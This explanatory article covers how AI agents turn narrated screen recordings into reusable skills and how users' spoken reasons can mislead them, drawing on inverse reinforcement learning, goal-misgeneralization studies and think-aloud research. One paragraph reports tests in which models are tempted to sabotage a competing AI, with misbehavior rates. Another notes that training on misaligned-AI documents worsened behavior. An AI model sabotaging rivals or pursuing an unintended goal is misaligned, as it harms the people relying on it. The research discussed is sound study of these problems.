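# Inferring What Users Want from Narrated Demonstrations, and Where Their Explanations Mislead

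## How a narrated recording becomes a skill

A narrated demonstration is a recording of someone performing a task and talking about it as they work. It belongs to programming by demonstration, a branch of computing research dating back to the 1980s in which a person shows a machine a procedure instead of writing code for it. The simplest form of this is the macro recorder, which stores a sequence of clicks and keystrokes and repeats it exactly. A macro tends to break when a button moves or a file has a new name, because it stores only these actions.

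In mid-2026 two AI companies revived the idea using language models. OpenAI released Record & Replay on June 18, according to its product change log, *ChatGPT Business* (2026). Anthropic released Record a skill on July 21, and Sood (2026) described it that day in *Forget prompts*. With either feature, the user does a task once on a Mac while a language model observes. The model then writes instructions for an AI agent, a model that can operate software by itself, to follow later.

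Anthropic's version also records users' speech. The company invites them to explain their work as they do it, assuming that speech will supply what the screen cannot show, especially the reasons for their choices. If that assumption holds, ten minutes of talk can replace a written procedure. But users may state a rule that they sincerely believe in but have never actually used, and the agent may end up following it.

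### The skill file

Both features produce a skill, which is a stored set of instructions, often a text file, that an AI agent follows when a similar task comes up. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and announced an open standard for them that December, according to its *Release notes* (2026). In the format described in Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, a skill is a folder containing at least a skill.md file. That file starts with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 200, followed by instructions in plain prose. The folder can also hold reference documents or scripts.

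Claude, Anthropic's model, first reads a skill's name and description. It uses the description to decide whether the skill fits the request, and opens the instructions only if it needs them. Anthropic's sample skill, a set of brand guidelines, lists color codes, fonts and their sizes, a rule for which logo goes on which background, and the kinds of document the guidelines cover.

The agent that later does the task works from a text, without the recording, so the text has to include everything the user wanted. The short description is surprisingly important, because a mistake there can lead the agent to use the skill for tasks where it does not belong, or to leave it out of tasks where it does.

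### Recording and drafting

To record in Claude, the user opens Cowork, the part of the Mac app that handles longer office tasks, and lets it see the screen and track the mouse and keyboard. The user then presses a start button, leaves the microphone on or mutes it, and does the task as usual. Anthropic says Claude receives video of the screen, clicks, typing and voice. The recording stops after about ten minutes and goes to Claude as it stands. That is enough time to do a routine task once, but not to show the odd cases that turn up twice a year, so users mostly describe those cases or leave them out.

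In OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, the user starts from a suggested prompt and adds any helpful context before approving the recording and demonstrating the task. Codex, the company's agent for coding and computer work, observes the actions and the contents of windows. OpenAI does not mention a microphone. *How to create skills using screen recordings*, a comparison in the newsletter Verses Over Variables, states outright that OpenAI's feature leaves out narration, which the writer considers the more valuable half.

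OpenAI's user therefore types what Anthropic's user would say aloud. *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you*, in Tom's Guide, gives seven sample prompts. In the prompt for a recurring report, the user tells ChatGPT to note the date range, filters, new file name and folder, and to ask for a new reporting period on every later run. In several others, the user tells it not to send or publish anything until the user approves.

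When the recording ends, the model drafts a skill. Claude shows its draft on a card, where the user can open the text and then save or dismiss it. If the recording overlaps with a skill the user already has, Claude proposes changes to that skill instead, so the user can revise a skill by recording another demonstration. Codex's draft lists the steps and the inputs they require, and it also explains which situations call for the skill and how the agent can verify the result.

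Of these, only the steps are more or less visible in the recording. When someone downloads the June report, for example, the recording shows a click on "June" in a menu. It doesn't show that the month will change next time while the report's other settings stay the same, so the model has to guess which settings are inputs or learn this from the user. OpenAI therefore advises users to state their goal, and any inputs that might vary, before they start. It also advises them to add "hidden preferences" to the draft afterwards, such as naming conventions, field defaults and decision points. Tom's Guide similarly advises users to read the draft before running it and add any unwritten rules and exceptions.

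The draft is especially important because little of the recording is kept. Anthropic says it retains neither the video nor the audio, though a set of screenshots stays in the Cowork task until the user deletes the task. The user's words seem to survive only in what Claude wrote down, so a colleague who later doubts a rule in the skill cannot play back the explanation behind it.

### Reusing the skill

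From then on, a recorded skill works like a handwritten one. Claude can load it when a request matches its description, or the user can call it with a slash command, as in 华尔街见闻's *Claude重磅上新*, a Chinese hands-on report from July 2026. In Codex, the user opens a new thread, asks for the skill and supplies the values that differ this time. The agent then uses whatever tools it has, which may include the mouse and keyboard, a browser or a connected service. Because the skill contains instructions rather than a macro's recorded clicks, the agent can follow different steps from the user's.

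Sometimes an agent learns a task but has no way to carry it out. The Rundown AI tried to teach Claude to upload a large local video to YouTube through the Safari browser. Claude learned the steps, but Safari did not support the browser actions it needed, and the alternative method, through Chrome, could not handle so large a file. Such a failure is easy to notice, but a misunderstanding of what the user wants can be much harder to spot, because the agent may complete every step without an error and still do the wrong thing.

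Unnoticed mistakes in a skill can also spread when the skill is shared. Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude* explains how to share a skill with colleagues or publish it to a whole organization, if the organization's settings allow it. *Record and Replay* (Vaughan, 2026) lists more than a dozen tools that read the same skill file unchanged, including Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. A teammate who never saw the demonstration can therefore run the skill in another company's product.

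Anthropic has barely changed the recording procedure since the summer. It offered the feature on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August and had added the Ultra plan by late November. The feature still runs only on Macs and is not available to Free or Enterprise users.

OpenAI's Record & Replay now also works in ChatGPT Work, and in August the company added Computer History, as 9to5Mac reported in *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*. Computer History stays off until the user turns it on, and according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, it covers only the apps and websites the user has chosen. IT Brief New Zealand reported that it logs clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps, turns the log into text summaries, and in some cases suggests a skill based on repeated work. MacStories noted that it records no screenshots or audio.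 A skill that starts this way is based on many repetitions rather than the single demonstration usually behind a recorded skill, but the user has not explained any of those repetitions.

### What the talk is meant to add

Anthropic tells users in a short tip that narration "gives Claude context it can't get from your screen alone", such as why they skip a step or how they choose between two options. 华尔街见闻 goes further and credits the feature with capturing the judgment implicit in the work. On this view, Claude can learn what the user wants from the narration, in addition to seeing what the user did on the screen.

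A user's intent is the goal, constraints, preferences and limits of application that the user wants respected in future cases. A recording contains only past cases, so a skill can match it perfectly and still miss the intent. Such a skill is misgeneralized. It reproduces the demonstrated cases but pursues the wrong goal or follows the wrong rule in new ones.

Not everything people say while they work is relevant to their intent. For example, a bookkeeper who records herself going through the week's invoices makes five kinds of remarks.

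1. Descriptions of actions: "I'm opening the next one and dragging it to the Hold folder." The screen already shows this, though her words may help the model group a dozen clicks into one step.
2. Mentions of what she is looking at: "Supplier name, then the total at the bottom." This adds something, because the video shows the whole invoice and gives no sign of which part she is reading.
3. Goals: "I want everything due on Friday paid today."
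4. Stated reasons, which say why she made a choice: "I'm leaving this one because the total doesn't match the order."
5. General rules, often with "always", "never" or "unless" in them: "I never pay on a reminder unless the original invoice is in the system."

Anthropic's two examples of useful narration are stated reasons and general rules. OpenAI asks for goals before the recording and, mostly, general rules after it.

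A stated reason can sound like a general rule, but the model has to infer more from it. The bookkeeper said which cases her rule about reminders covers and what the exception is. Her reason for leaving one invoice is about that invoice, so if Claude turns it into an instruction for all invoices, it is adding a generalization she didn't state.

### Three invoices

Bookkeeping is close to what the companies have in mind. Sood suggests using the recording feature to organize invoices in a spreadsheet, and a customer quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Skills* already uses skills for management accounting.

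Suppose the bookkeeper sets aside three invoices and pays the rest. All three are above 5,000 dollars and come from new suppliers. The others are smaller and come from firms she has paid for years. As she moves the three, she says, "I skip these because they are large."

Claude might reasonably write, "Set aside invoices over $5,000 for manual review." But she said "large" without giving a figure, and any cut-off between the largest invoice she paid and the smallest she held would fit the recording equally well. The instruction also extends her remark about three invoices to every future invoice.

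The suppliers are a bigger problem because the three large invoices are also the three from new suppliers. Her actions fit either rule, and only her remark favors size. A probability calculation can determine how much weight to give that remark. The two rules would give different results for two later invoices, one for 8,000 dollars from a supplier the firm has used for ten years and one for 900 dollars from a supplier it has never used.

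| What governed her choice | What she would do with the $8,000 invoice, old supplier | What she would do with the $900 invoice, new supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Size alone | Set aside | Pay |
| Newness alone | Pay | Set aside |
| Size and newness, both required | Pay | Pay |
| Size or newness, either sufficient | Set aside | Set aside |

An agent with a skill built on her remark behaves as in the top row, whichever row is true. If newness alone governed her choice, the remark is a misreport, meaning a stated reason or rule that did not govern the speaker's behavior. The agent then gets both invoices wrong. It holds up an old supplier's payment, which is a nuisance, and pays a new supplier whose bank details nobody has checked, which could be much worse.

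In the last two rows, her remark is true but incomplete, because she never mentioned a condition or step that governed the behavior. The agent gets one invoice wrong instead of two. Whole steps can go missing from the recording in the same way. If she glances at a list of approved suppliers pinned above her desk, the camera on her screen does not capture it, and the microphone does not either unless she mentions the list.

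A misreport can be honest and still lead to a useful skill. The bookkeeper may want every large invoice reviewed, even though she has been reacting to unfamiliar names out of habit. In that case, a skill based on her remark serves her better than one that copies her behavior, because the remark describes what she wants. Claude can't distinguish this case from the harmful one from the remark alone.

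The review step doesn't offer much protection either. The bookkeeper opens the card, reads that the agent will set aside invoices over 5,000 dollars, recognizes her own explanation and clicks Save. Reading the card would probably catch a case where Claude misheard her, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake in her own explanation. If a condition was omitted, the card has no sentence about it for her to object to.

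## Why actions leave the goal open and what a spoken reason adds

The three invoices the bookkeeper held were all large and all from new suppliers, so a rule about size and a rule about new suppliers fit them equally well. Recording her for longer might not help, because if she held thirty such invoices, both rules would still fit all of them.

Computer scientists know this problem from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which is a formula that scores outcomes or states by how much the user wants them, and an agent learns by trial and error to score well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behavior and infers the reward function that would explain it.

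### Many reward functions fit the same behavior

Ng and Russell stated the inverse problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and described the whole set of reward functions that would make a given behavior optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this set can be infinite even if the learner knows what the demonstrator would do in every situation that can arise in the environment. The set always includes a useless reward function that scores every outcome zero and so makes every behavior optimal, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) mention in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

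Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every score leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. If the bookkeeper's firm only ever received large invoices from new suppliers and small ones from old suppliers, nobody would need to know which rule she follows. The ambiguity would matter once a new supplier sent a small invoice, such as one for 900 dollars.

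Skalse and colleagues also list the ways a reward function can change without changing the behavior. For example, it can give any score to events that cannot happen in the demonstrator's environment. If the agent later works somewhere these events can happen, those arbitrary scores start to influence what it does.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed how ambiguous the goal remains under the standard models of a demonstrator. When the model allows for some demonstrator error, the ambiguity is low as long as the agent stays in the environment where it learned. In a new environment, the ambiguity can be too large to guarantee good behavior.

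Watching the same person do different tasks helps narrow down their goals. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a single task can never identify the reward function, but two reward functions that recommend the same behavior in every possible task can differ only by a constant, which has no practical effect. A ten-minute recording of one routine task is therefore poor evidence of the user's goals, however carefully they perform it.

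### A demonstrator who sometimes slips

People make mistakes, so a learner that expects perfect behavior will sometimes find that no sensible reward function fits. Ziebart and colleagues handle this with a model in which the demonstrator usually, but not always, picks the better option. It gives each possible course of action, or path, a probability:

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here ζ is a path, and f(ζ) counts its features, such as left turns on a drive. The weights θ specify how much the demonstrator likes or dislikes each feature, so θ · f(ζ) is the total reward of the path. Z(θ) is the sum of the same exponential over all possible paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add to 1. Two paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

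Many probability distributions over paths would match the demonstrator's average feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues arrived at this formula by choosing the one with maximum entropy, which adds no further preference among paths. To fit the model, the learner adjusts the weights until the predicted feature counts equal those in the demonstrations.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using 22 features such as road type and turns. On trips not used to train the model, its predicted routes matched the real ones for 79 percent of the distance, compared with 72 percent for a model that predicted the fastest route. The method can recover useful preferences from imperfect behavior, provided that the features vary separately, as they do for taxi drivers, who face many combinations of highways and left turns.

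The bookkeeper's features don't vary separately. Suppose that paying an invoice scores 0 and setting it aside scores *a* + *b* − 3, where *a* counts only if the invoice is large and *b* only if the supplier is new. The formula then gives these probabilities of setting an invoice aside:

| Weights | Large, new supplier | Small, old supplier | Large, old supplier | Small, new supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
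| *a* = 6, *b* = 0 | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| *a* = 0, *b* = 6 | 95% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| *a* = 3, *b* = 3 | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% |

The recording contains only the kinds of invoice in the first two columns, where the three rows are identical. Any other weights that add up to 6 would fit just as well, including *a* = 10 and *b* = −4, which would mean she favors paying new suppliers.

The model of the demonstrator can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that if a learner is even slightly wrong about how much less the demonstrator values later rewards than immediate ones, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward function will be close to the true one. This is a worst-case result, and errors in practice may be much smaller. But a learner that uses narration must also make an assumption about how people's remarks relate to what they want, and there is no obvious reason why that should be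 easier to get right.

### Capable agents with the wrong goal

A learner can go wrong in a similar way even when nobody has to infer the reward function. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

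The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only the coin. But in training, going right happened to earn the same reward, and it seems to have been easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. A skill learned from recorded work can misgeneralize in the same way. Agents did much better at finding the coin when just 2 percent of the training levels had it in a random place, because those levels separated the two goals.

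In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. It's hard to call this a mistake, since nothing in its training showed whether the color or the shape mattered.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to any learning system, provided the system is also capable of the intended task. In one example, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and it trained with an expert partner that demonstrated this order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. Because the agent had learned to copy whoever was with it, it kept following its partner and repeatedly lost points, even though it could observe its own rewards.

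They also found a case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The prompt also included a written instruction to give the answer once all the variables were known. When they then gave Gopher 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded, "What's 6?"

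Gopher is several generations old, and a current model would probably answer 8. But the setup resembles a recorded skill in that the few examples are all alike in a way nobody intended. Gopher followed the examples even though the written instruction was correct.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) later looked more closely at which wrong goals agents learn. They trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, most of them first with one target and then with another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were orderly enough that a single score for each object predicted about 90 percent of held-out choices. Shape generally influenced the agents more than color did. Goals from the first stage persisted through the second, and agents that already valued one feature were less likely to value a new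 one.

The findings come from small networks in mazes, so applying them directly to Claude writing a skill would be a stretch. But if conspicuous features have an advantage there too, the invoice's size would have an advantage over the supplier's newness, because the amount is printed on every invoice and the bookkeeper's history with the supplier may not be on the screen.

Changes to training may also help prevent goal misgeneralization. Training usually aims for a high average score across many environments, so an agent can do well overall while failing in the rare ones where the intended goal and another goal call for different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training an agent to minimize its regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, in the environment where that gap is largest. In theory, this rules out goal misgeneralization,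 while training for the average does not. In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust than standard training, though they didn't always find the ideal solution. They also need a large supply of varied environments, which a user with one recording doesn't have.

### What learners do with a reason

An explanation can partly make up for the missing cases. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) showed this with agents that had to find the odd one out among several objects. During training, the correct object differed from the others in color, shape and texture, so an agent could use any of the three to identify it. Some agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one of these features.

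Lampinen and colleagues then tested the agents on sets of objects where each feature had a different odd one out. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by color. Agents trained with explanations chose by the feature their explanations named more than 85 percent of the time, although choosing by that feature had never earned more reward than choosing by the others.

This is encouraging if the explanation is right. But all three explanations fit the training objects equally well, and the agents adopted whichever one they were given. If a teacher had cared about texture but talked about color, the agents would presumably have learned color, and the training rewards would not have corrected them.

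Something similar happens with language models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same chats expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transportation, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions.

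Reasons can also matter more than the examples themselves. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports on tests that tempt a model to do harm, for instance by sabotaging a competing AI. Training on examples of good behavior only reduced the rate of misbehavior from 22 to 15 percent. When Anthropic rewrote the responses in those examples to include the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3 percent.

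OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less promising results for a related method. Training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in closely related situations, but the effect tended to disappear after later reasoning training and did not carry over to more realistic tests. So explanations given early in training may not last. A skill file avoids this problem because the agent reads it at the time of the task, but this also means the agent reads any false reason in the file whenever it uses the skill.

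In all these experiments, the researchers chose the reasons and knew what they wanted the model to learn. But a learner listening to the bookkeeper has to consider whether her reason is true.

### How much weight the remark deserves

We can treat narration as evidence, as we do actions. Let *r*, the reliability of a stated reason, be the probability that the reason someone gives is the one that governed their choice. For simplicity, suppose the bookkeeper follows either the size rule or the newness rule, accidentally departs from her rule 5 percent of the time, and always names one of the two rules when she explains herself.

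If the size rule and the newness rule start out equally likely, the three skips leave them equally likely, because both rules predict each skip with a probability of 95 percent. Then she says, "I skip these because they are large." She would say this with probability *r* if size governed her choice, and with probability 1 − *r* if newness did. After the remark, the probability of the size rule is therefore *r*.

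Next, she sets aside a 900-dollar invoice from a new supplier and says nothing. Under the newness rule, she would do this 95 percent of the time. Under the size rule it has to be a slip, which happens 5 percent of the time. The action therefore favors newness by 19 to 1, and the odds of size against newness become:

*r* / (1 − *r*) × 1/19

With *r* = 0.95, the remark is fairly trustworthy and favors size by 19 to 1, but the single silent skip cancels it and returns the learner to even odds. The table gives the results for other values of *r* and for a second skip of the same kind.

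| Reliability *r* | Probability of "large" after the remark | After one silent skip | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With *r* = 1, the probability never changes. Even if the bookkeeper set aside a hundred small invoices from new suppliers, the learner would have to treat every one as a slip. A skill that copies her remark into an instruction has the same defect, because it gives the agent no way to discount the remark. Finding the true value of *r* requires experiments on whether people know why they made their choices.

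A single number for reliability also assumes that she is just as likely to misname one rule as the other. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often people say "large" when size governs their choice than when newness does. Suppose that bookkeepers mention size 95 percent of the time when it is the real reason, but also 60 percent of the time when newness is, perhaps because "large" sounds more professional than "I don't know these people". Because they often give this reason under either rule, the remark is weak evidence, even if it is often true. It raises the probability of the size rule only from 0.50 to 0.61, and the silent skip then lowers it to 0.08.

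The result also changes if she might be following both rules, setting aside any invoice that is large or comes from a new supplier. Suppose the three possibilities start out equally likely, and someone who follows both rules would mention size half the time. With *r* = 0.95, the remark and the silent skip together give the combined rule a probability of 0.83 and each single rule 0.08, so her remark was probably true but incomplete.

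A learner that trusts her completely (*r* = 1) could not learn anything from the silent skip if it had only two rules to choose from. With the combined rule available, it can accept her remark and still conclude, with probability 0.90, that she also sets aside invoices from new suppliers. So some apparent misreports may be omissions, and a learner can only tell them apart if it considers both. A large invoice from an old supplier would help settle whether her remark was a misreport or an omission.

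### Masked IRL

Robotics researchers have built systems that combine demonstrations with language in roughly this way, though without an explicit *r*. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, start from the idea that a demonstration shows how to do a task and language specifies what matters in it. Their robot arm carries a coffee mug across a table, near a laptop and a person. If a user guides the arm in a curve, the curve alone doesn't show whether the robot should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, or just move in curves.

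The robot represents each moment as 19 numbers. Twelve give the gripper's position and rotation, three the person's position, three the laptop's position, and one the table's height. The basic learner is a neural network that takes these numbers and an instruction and outputs a reward. Hwang and colleagues train it with the maximum-entropy model to make the demonstrated paths more probable than the alternatives. With few demonstrations, the reward easily comes to depend on details unrelated to the user's preference.

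Their first addition is a relevance mask. They give the instruction and a description of the scene to a language model, GPT-4o, which marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For "Stay away from the laptop", it should mark the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant and the rest as irrelevant.

The second addition is the masking loss, a penalty that teaches the network to ignore whatever the mask leaves out. During training, the system adds random noise to one number at a time and checks how much the reward changes:

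masking loss = average over demonstrations of Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s with number j disturbed) − r(s)|

In this formula, *r* is the learned reward rather than the reliability, *s* is the state of the scene, and mⱼ is the mask for number *j*. The sum runs over all states and all 19 numbers. Because 1 − mⱼ is zero for relevant numbers, the masking loss penalizes the network only for sensitivity to irrelevant ones. The system minimizes the ordinary maximum-entropy loss plus λ times the masking loss, where λ sets the weight of the mask relative to the demonstrations.

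The third addition deals with vague instructions. If the user just says "Stay away", a second language model, GPT-5, receives the instruction, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the same two points. The shortest path is roughly what the robot would take without any preferences to follow, so how the demonstration differs from it is a clue to what the user cares about. If the demonstration swings away from the table, GPT-5 can complete the instruction as "Stay away from the table". When several completions fit, it can return more than one.

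For the simulated tests, Hwang and colleagues defined five features: the orientation of the mug, and distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. A simulated user could want more of each feature, want less of it, or not care. That gives 242 possible preferences, excluding the user who cares about none of them. They measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two paths. Masked IRL did up to 15 percent better than earlier methods that used language and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

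They also tested the method on a real robot arm with 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. Two experts guided the arm by hand, following assigned preferences. The gap between the path chosen with the learned reward and the best available path was 45 percent smaller than with the earlier method when GPT-4o supplied the masks, and 59 percent smaller when the masks were perfect.

For the vague instructions, Hwang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's masks with the correct ones. Precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that actually were, recall is the share of relevant numbers that were marked, and F1 combines the two.

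| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Clarification helps overall, but it improves only precision. GPT-5 recovered the intended instruction 76 percent of the time. Recall falls slightly because the clarified instructions led GPT-4o to discard a few more numbers that mattered. This is the more worrying kind of error, because the masking loss then trains the network to ignore something the user cares about.

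A misreport would cause the same error on a larger scale. Suppose a laptop is beside a person, and a user guides the mug in a wide curve to keep hot coffee away from the person but says, "Stay away from the laptop." Given what he said, GPT-4o would correctly mark the laptop as relevant and the person as irrelevant. The person, who is the true reason for the curve, is then masked out, and the masking loss penalizes any sensitivity to the person. The laptop also explains the demonstration well, so the error stays hidden until somebody moves the laptop to the other end of the table and the robot carries the coffee past the person.

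More demonstrations might help, but only if they separated the laptop from the person. The maximum-entropy loss would then push the network to take account of the person, while the masking loss would push it to ignore the person. The result would depend on λ, which Hwang and colleagues set to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot. A larger λ gives the words more weight against the actions, much as a higher reliability does in the invoice example.

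Hwang and colleagues also tried a harsher version that replaces every number marked irrelevant with zero. This is like assuming perfect reliability, because no later demonstration can restore the discarded information. It did poorly with GPT-4o's imperfect masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the masking loss did much better. That is a good sign for the softer approach, but it doesn't test misreports, because the paper's instructions were either clear or vague, never false. With the clear instructions in the table, GPT-4o kept every relevant number.

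The comparison with the shortest path could expose some false instructions. If a user says "laptop" and the path bends only around the person, the words and the movement don't match. But Hwang and colleagues use the comparison only to fill in what the user left unsaid, and they prompt GPT-5 to keep the user's exact wording.

### Inferring the intent without narration

Another option is to have a language model infer the reason, so the user doesn't have to say anything. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) also compares demonstrations with reference paths such as the shortest one, then has a language model summarize the user's intent from the differences. The summary is meant to be at the right level of generality, such as "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics" instead of "avoid coffee above laptop".

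GIFT then uses this summary to handle new objects without retraining the reward function. Suppose the robot has learned to pack a paintbrush, and the inferred intent is to pack art supplies. When the robot finds molding clay, the language model matches it to the paintbrush because both are art supplies, and the system scores the clay as if it were a paintbrush. A toothbrush has a similar name and a broomstick has a similar shape, but neither is an art supply.

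Amin and colleagues tested this on four tasks with more than 50 new objects. GIFT picked the user's preferred path more often than methods that matched objects by appearance or name. It also beat a version in which the language model matched the objects without an inferred intent. GIFT beat the next best method by about 20 percent on packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, and by 7 percent on the two simpler tasks.

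A method without narration can't be misled by a misreport. But when the demonstrations fit several intents, the language model has to base its summary on general knowledge of what people usually want. Amin and colleagues give the example of a metal paintbrush, a wooden pencil and a screwdriver, which someone might sort into art supplies or into metal objects. General knowledge is often a good guide there. It helps much less with the bookkeeper, because checking large invoices and checking new suppliers are both ordinary things to do.

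GIFT would have to choose one of them or some mixture, and it doesn't estimate its confidence or abstain when uncertain. Amin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future versions could ask the user. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does something similar, naming the feature it is uncertain about before requesting more demonstrations.

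## What think-aloud studies show about speaking while working

Someone who narrates a recording is doing roughly what psychologists call thinking aloud, a research method in which people say what passes through their minds while they work. Researchers have used it to study chess players, students solving physics problems and people stuck on puzzles. They have also tested the method itself, mostly by comparing people who think aloud with people who do the same task in silence.

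Those tests matter for recorded skills because any mistake or gap in the bookkeeper's remarks can end up in the skill. Having to talk may also change how she works, an effect called reactivity, in which case the recording shows a way of handling invoices that she doesn't normally use.

### What people are able to report

Ericsson and Simon set out the main theory of thinking aloud in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and later expanded it into the book *Protocol Analysis*. They treated a remark as behavior that needs explaining, like a reaction time or an eye movement, and asked where in memory its content came from.

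Their answer depends on two kinds of memory. Short-term memory, which psychologists now usually call working memory, holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time. Long-term memory holds far more, but searching it takes time and can bring back the wrong thing. People can report what is in working memory now, or what was there earlier if they can still retrieve it. Anything else they say about their thinking is an inference.

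Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head attends to several intermediate results, such as 315, and can say them aloud. Someone adding 3 and 4 has no intermediate results to report, because the answer comes from long-term memory in one step. Recognizing a face is similar, as is any step that long practice has made automatic. If an unfamiliar supplier's name makes an invoice look wrong to the bookkeeper, she may be able to report only that it looks wrong.

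Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of speaking by how much extra work the speaker has to do.

| Level | What the speaker does | The bookkeeper's version | Expected effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says thoughts that are already in words | Mutters the total as she checks it | None |
| 2 | Puts other things she is attending to into words | Describes a logo that looks out of place | Slower work and some gaps in the report, but the same course of thought |
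| 3 | Filters her thoughts, or works out something extra | Says why she held an invoice | Possibly a different course of thought |

Level 3 covers more than explanations. For example, drivers who have to report every traffic hazard must keep checking whether what they see counts as one. But giving reasons is the typical case, because people often act without a reason in mind and have to produce one when asked. Producing it brings new information into working memory, where it can influence what they do next.

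Giving a reason doesn't always take this extra work. If the bookkeeper was already thinking "that's a lot of money" as she moved the invoice, she only has to say so, and the theory predicts little change. But a listener may not be able to tell whether she already had the reason in mind or has just worked it out.

### What giving reasons does to performance

In 1962, Gagné and Smith tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks between pegs. Participants who had to give a reason for every move solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves and later did better on a harder version. Ericsson and Simon also describe a follow-up in which people who only stated their reasons silently to themselves improved just as much. Working out the reasons seems to cause the change, so having users explain silently wouldn't prevent it.

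Plain thinking aloud has much less effect. In an experiment by Karpf, people had to discover which feature of a pair of letters mattered, such as size or color. The 40 who thought aloud solved about as many problems as the 20 who worked in silence, but took about 50 percent longer.

In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 comparisons between talking while working and working silently, with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between plain thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Asking people for descriptions or explanations improved their performance. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a 2019 review by Double and Birney, also notes this improvement. People tended to take longer on tasks with both kinds of talking.

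MeasuringU, a firm that studies how people use software, estimates that thinking aloud adds about 20 percent to the time people take on computer tasks. It also found that thinking aloud roughly doubled the share of participants who dropped out, but had little effect on its other measures. At that rate, a task recorded in ten minutes would take a little over eight minutes without narration.

An average effect near zero can hide tasks where talking helps and others where it hurts. Double and Birney mention a study of Raven's matrices, a reasoning test where people complete visual patterns. Older adults who thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points, although nobody had asked them to explain anything. Younger adults did not gain, and thinking aloud made no difference on three other tasks.

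Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, found larger effects in a study of 24 students. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the students chose the better of two gambles. It lowered accuracy by 14 points when they added three three-digit numbers in their heads, probably because talking competed with remembering the partial sums. It had no reliable effect on accuracy for anagrams or Raven's matrices.

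Each of these figures comes from only six students, so the exact sizes are not very reliable. But they conflict somewhat with Ericsson and Simon's theory. Under it, talking should not have changed accuracy on the gambles, because they consisted of numbers, which are easy to say aloud. Raven's matrices are visual, so they seemed more likely to show a change. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers can't reliably predict which tasks talking will affect and should compare results on each task with those of a silent group.

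They also suggested why the students did better on the gambles. Finding the better gamble takes tedious multiplication, and a student working in private might use a shortcut. With someone listening, the students may have tried harder. A bookkeeper who knows that Claude is recording might check a purchase order that she would skip on an ordinary Friday. Her skill would then include a check she rarely does, which she may or may not want.

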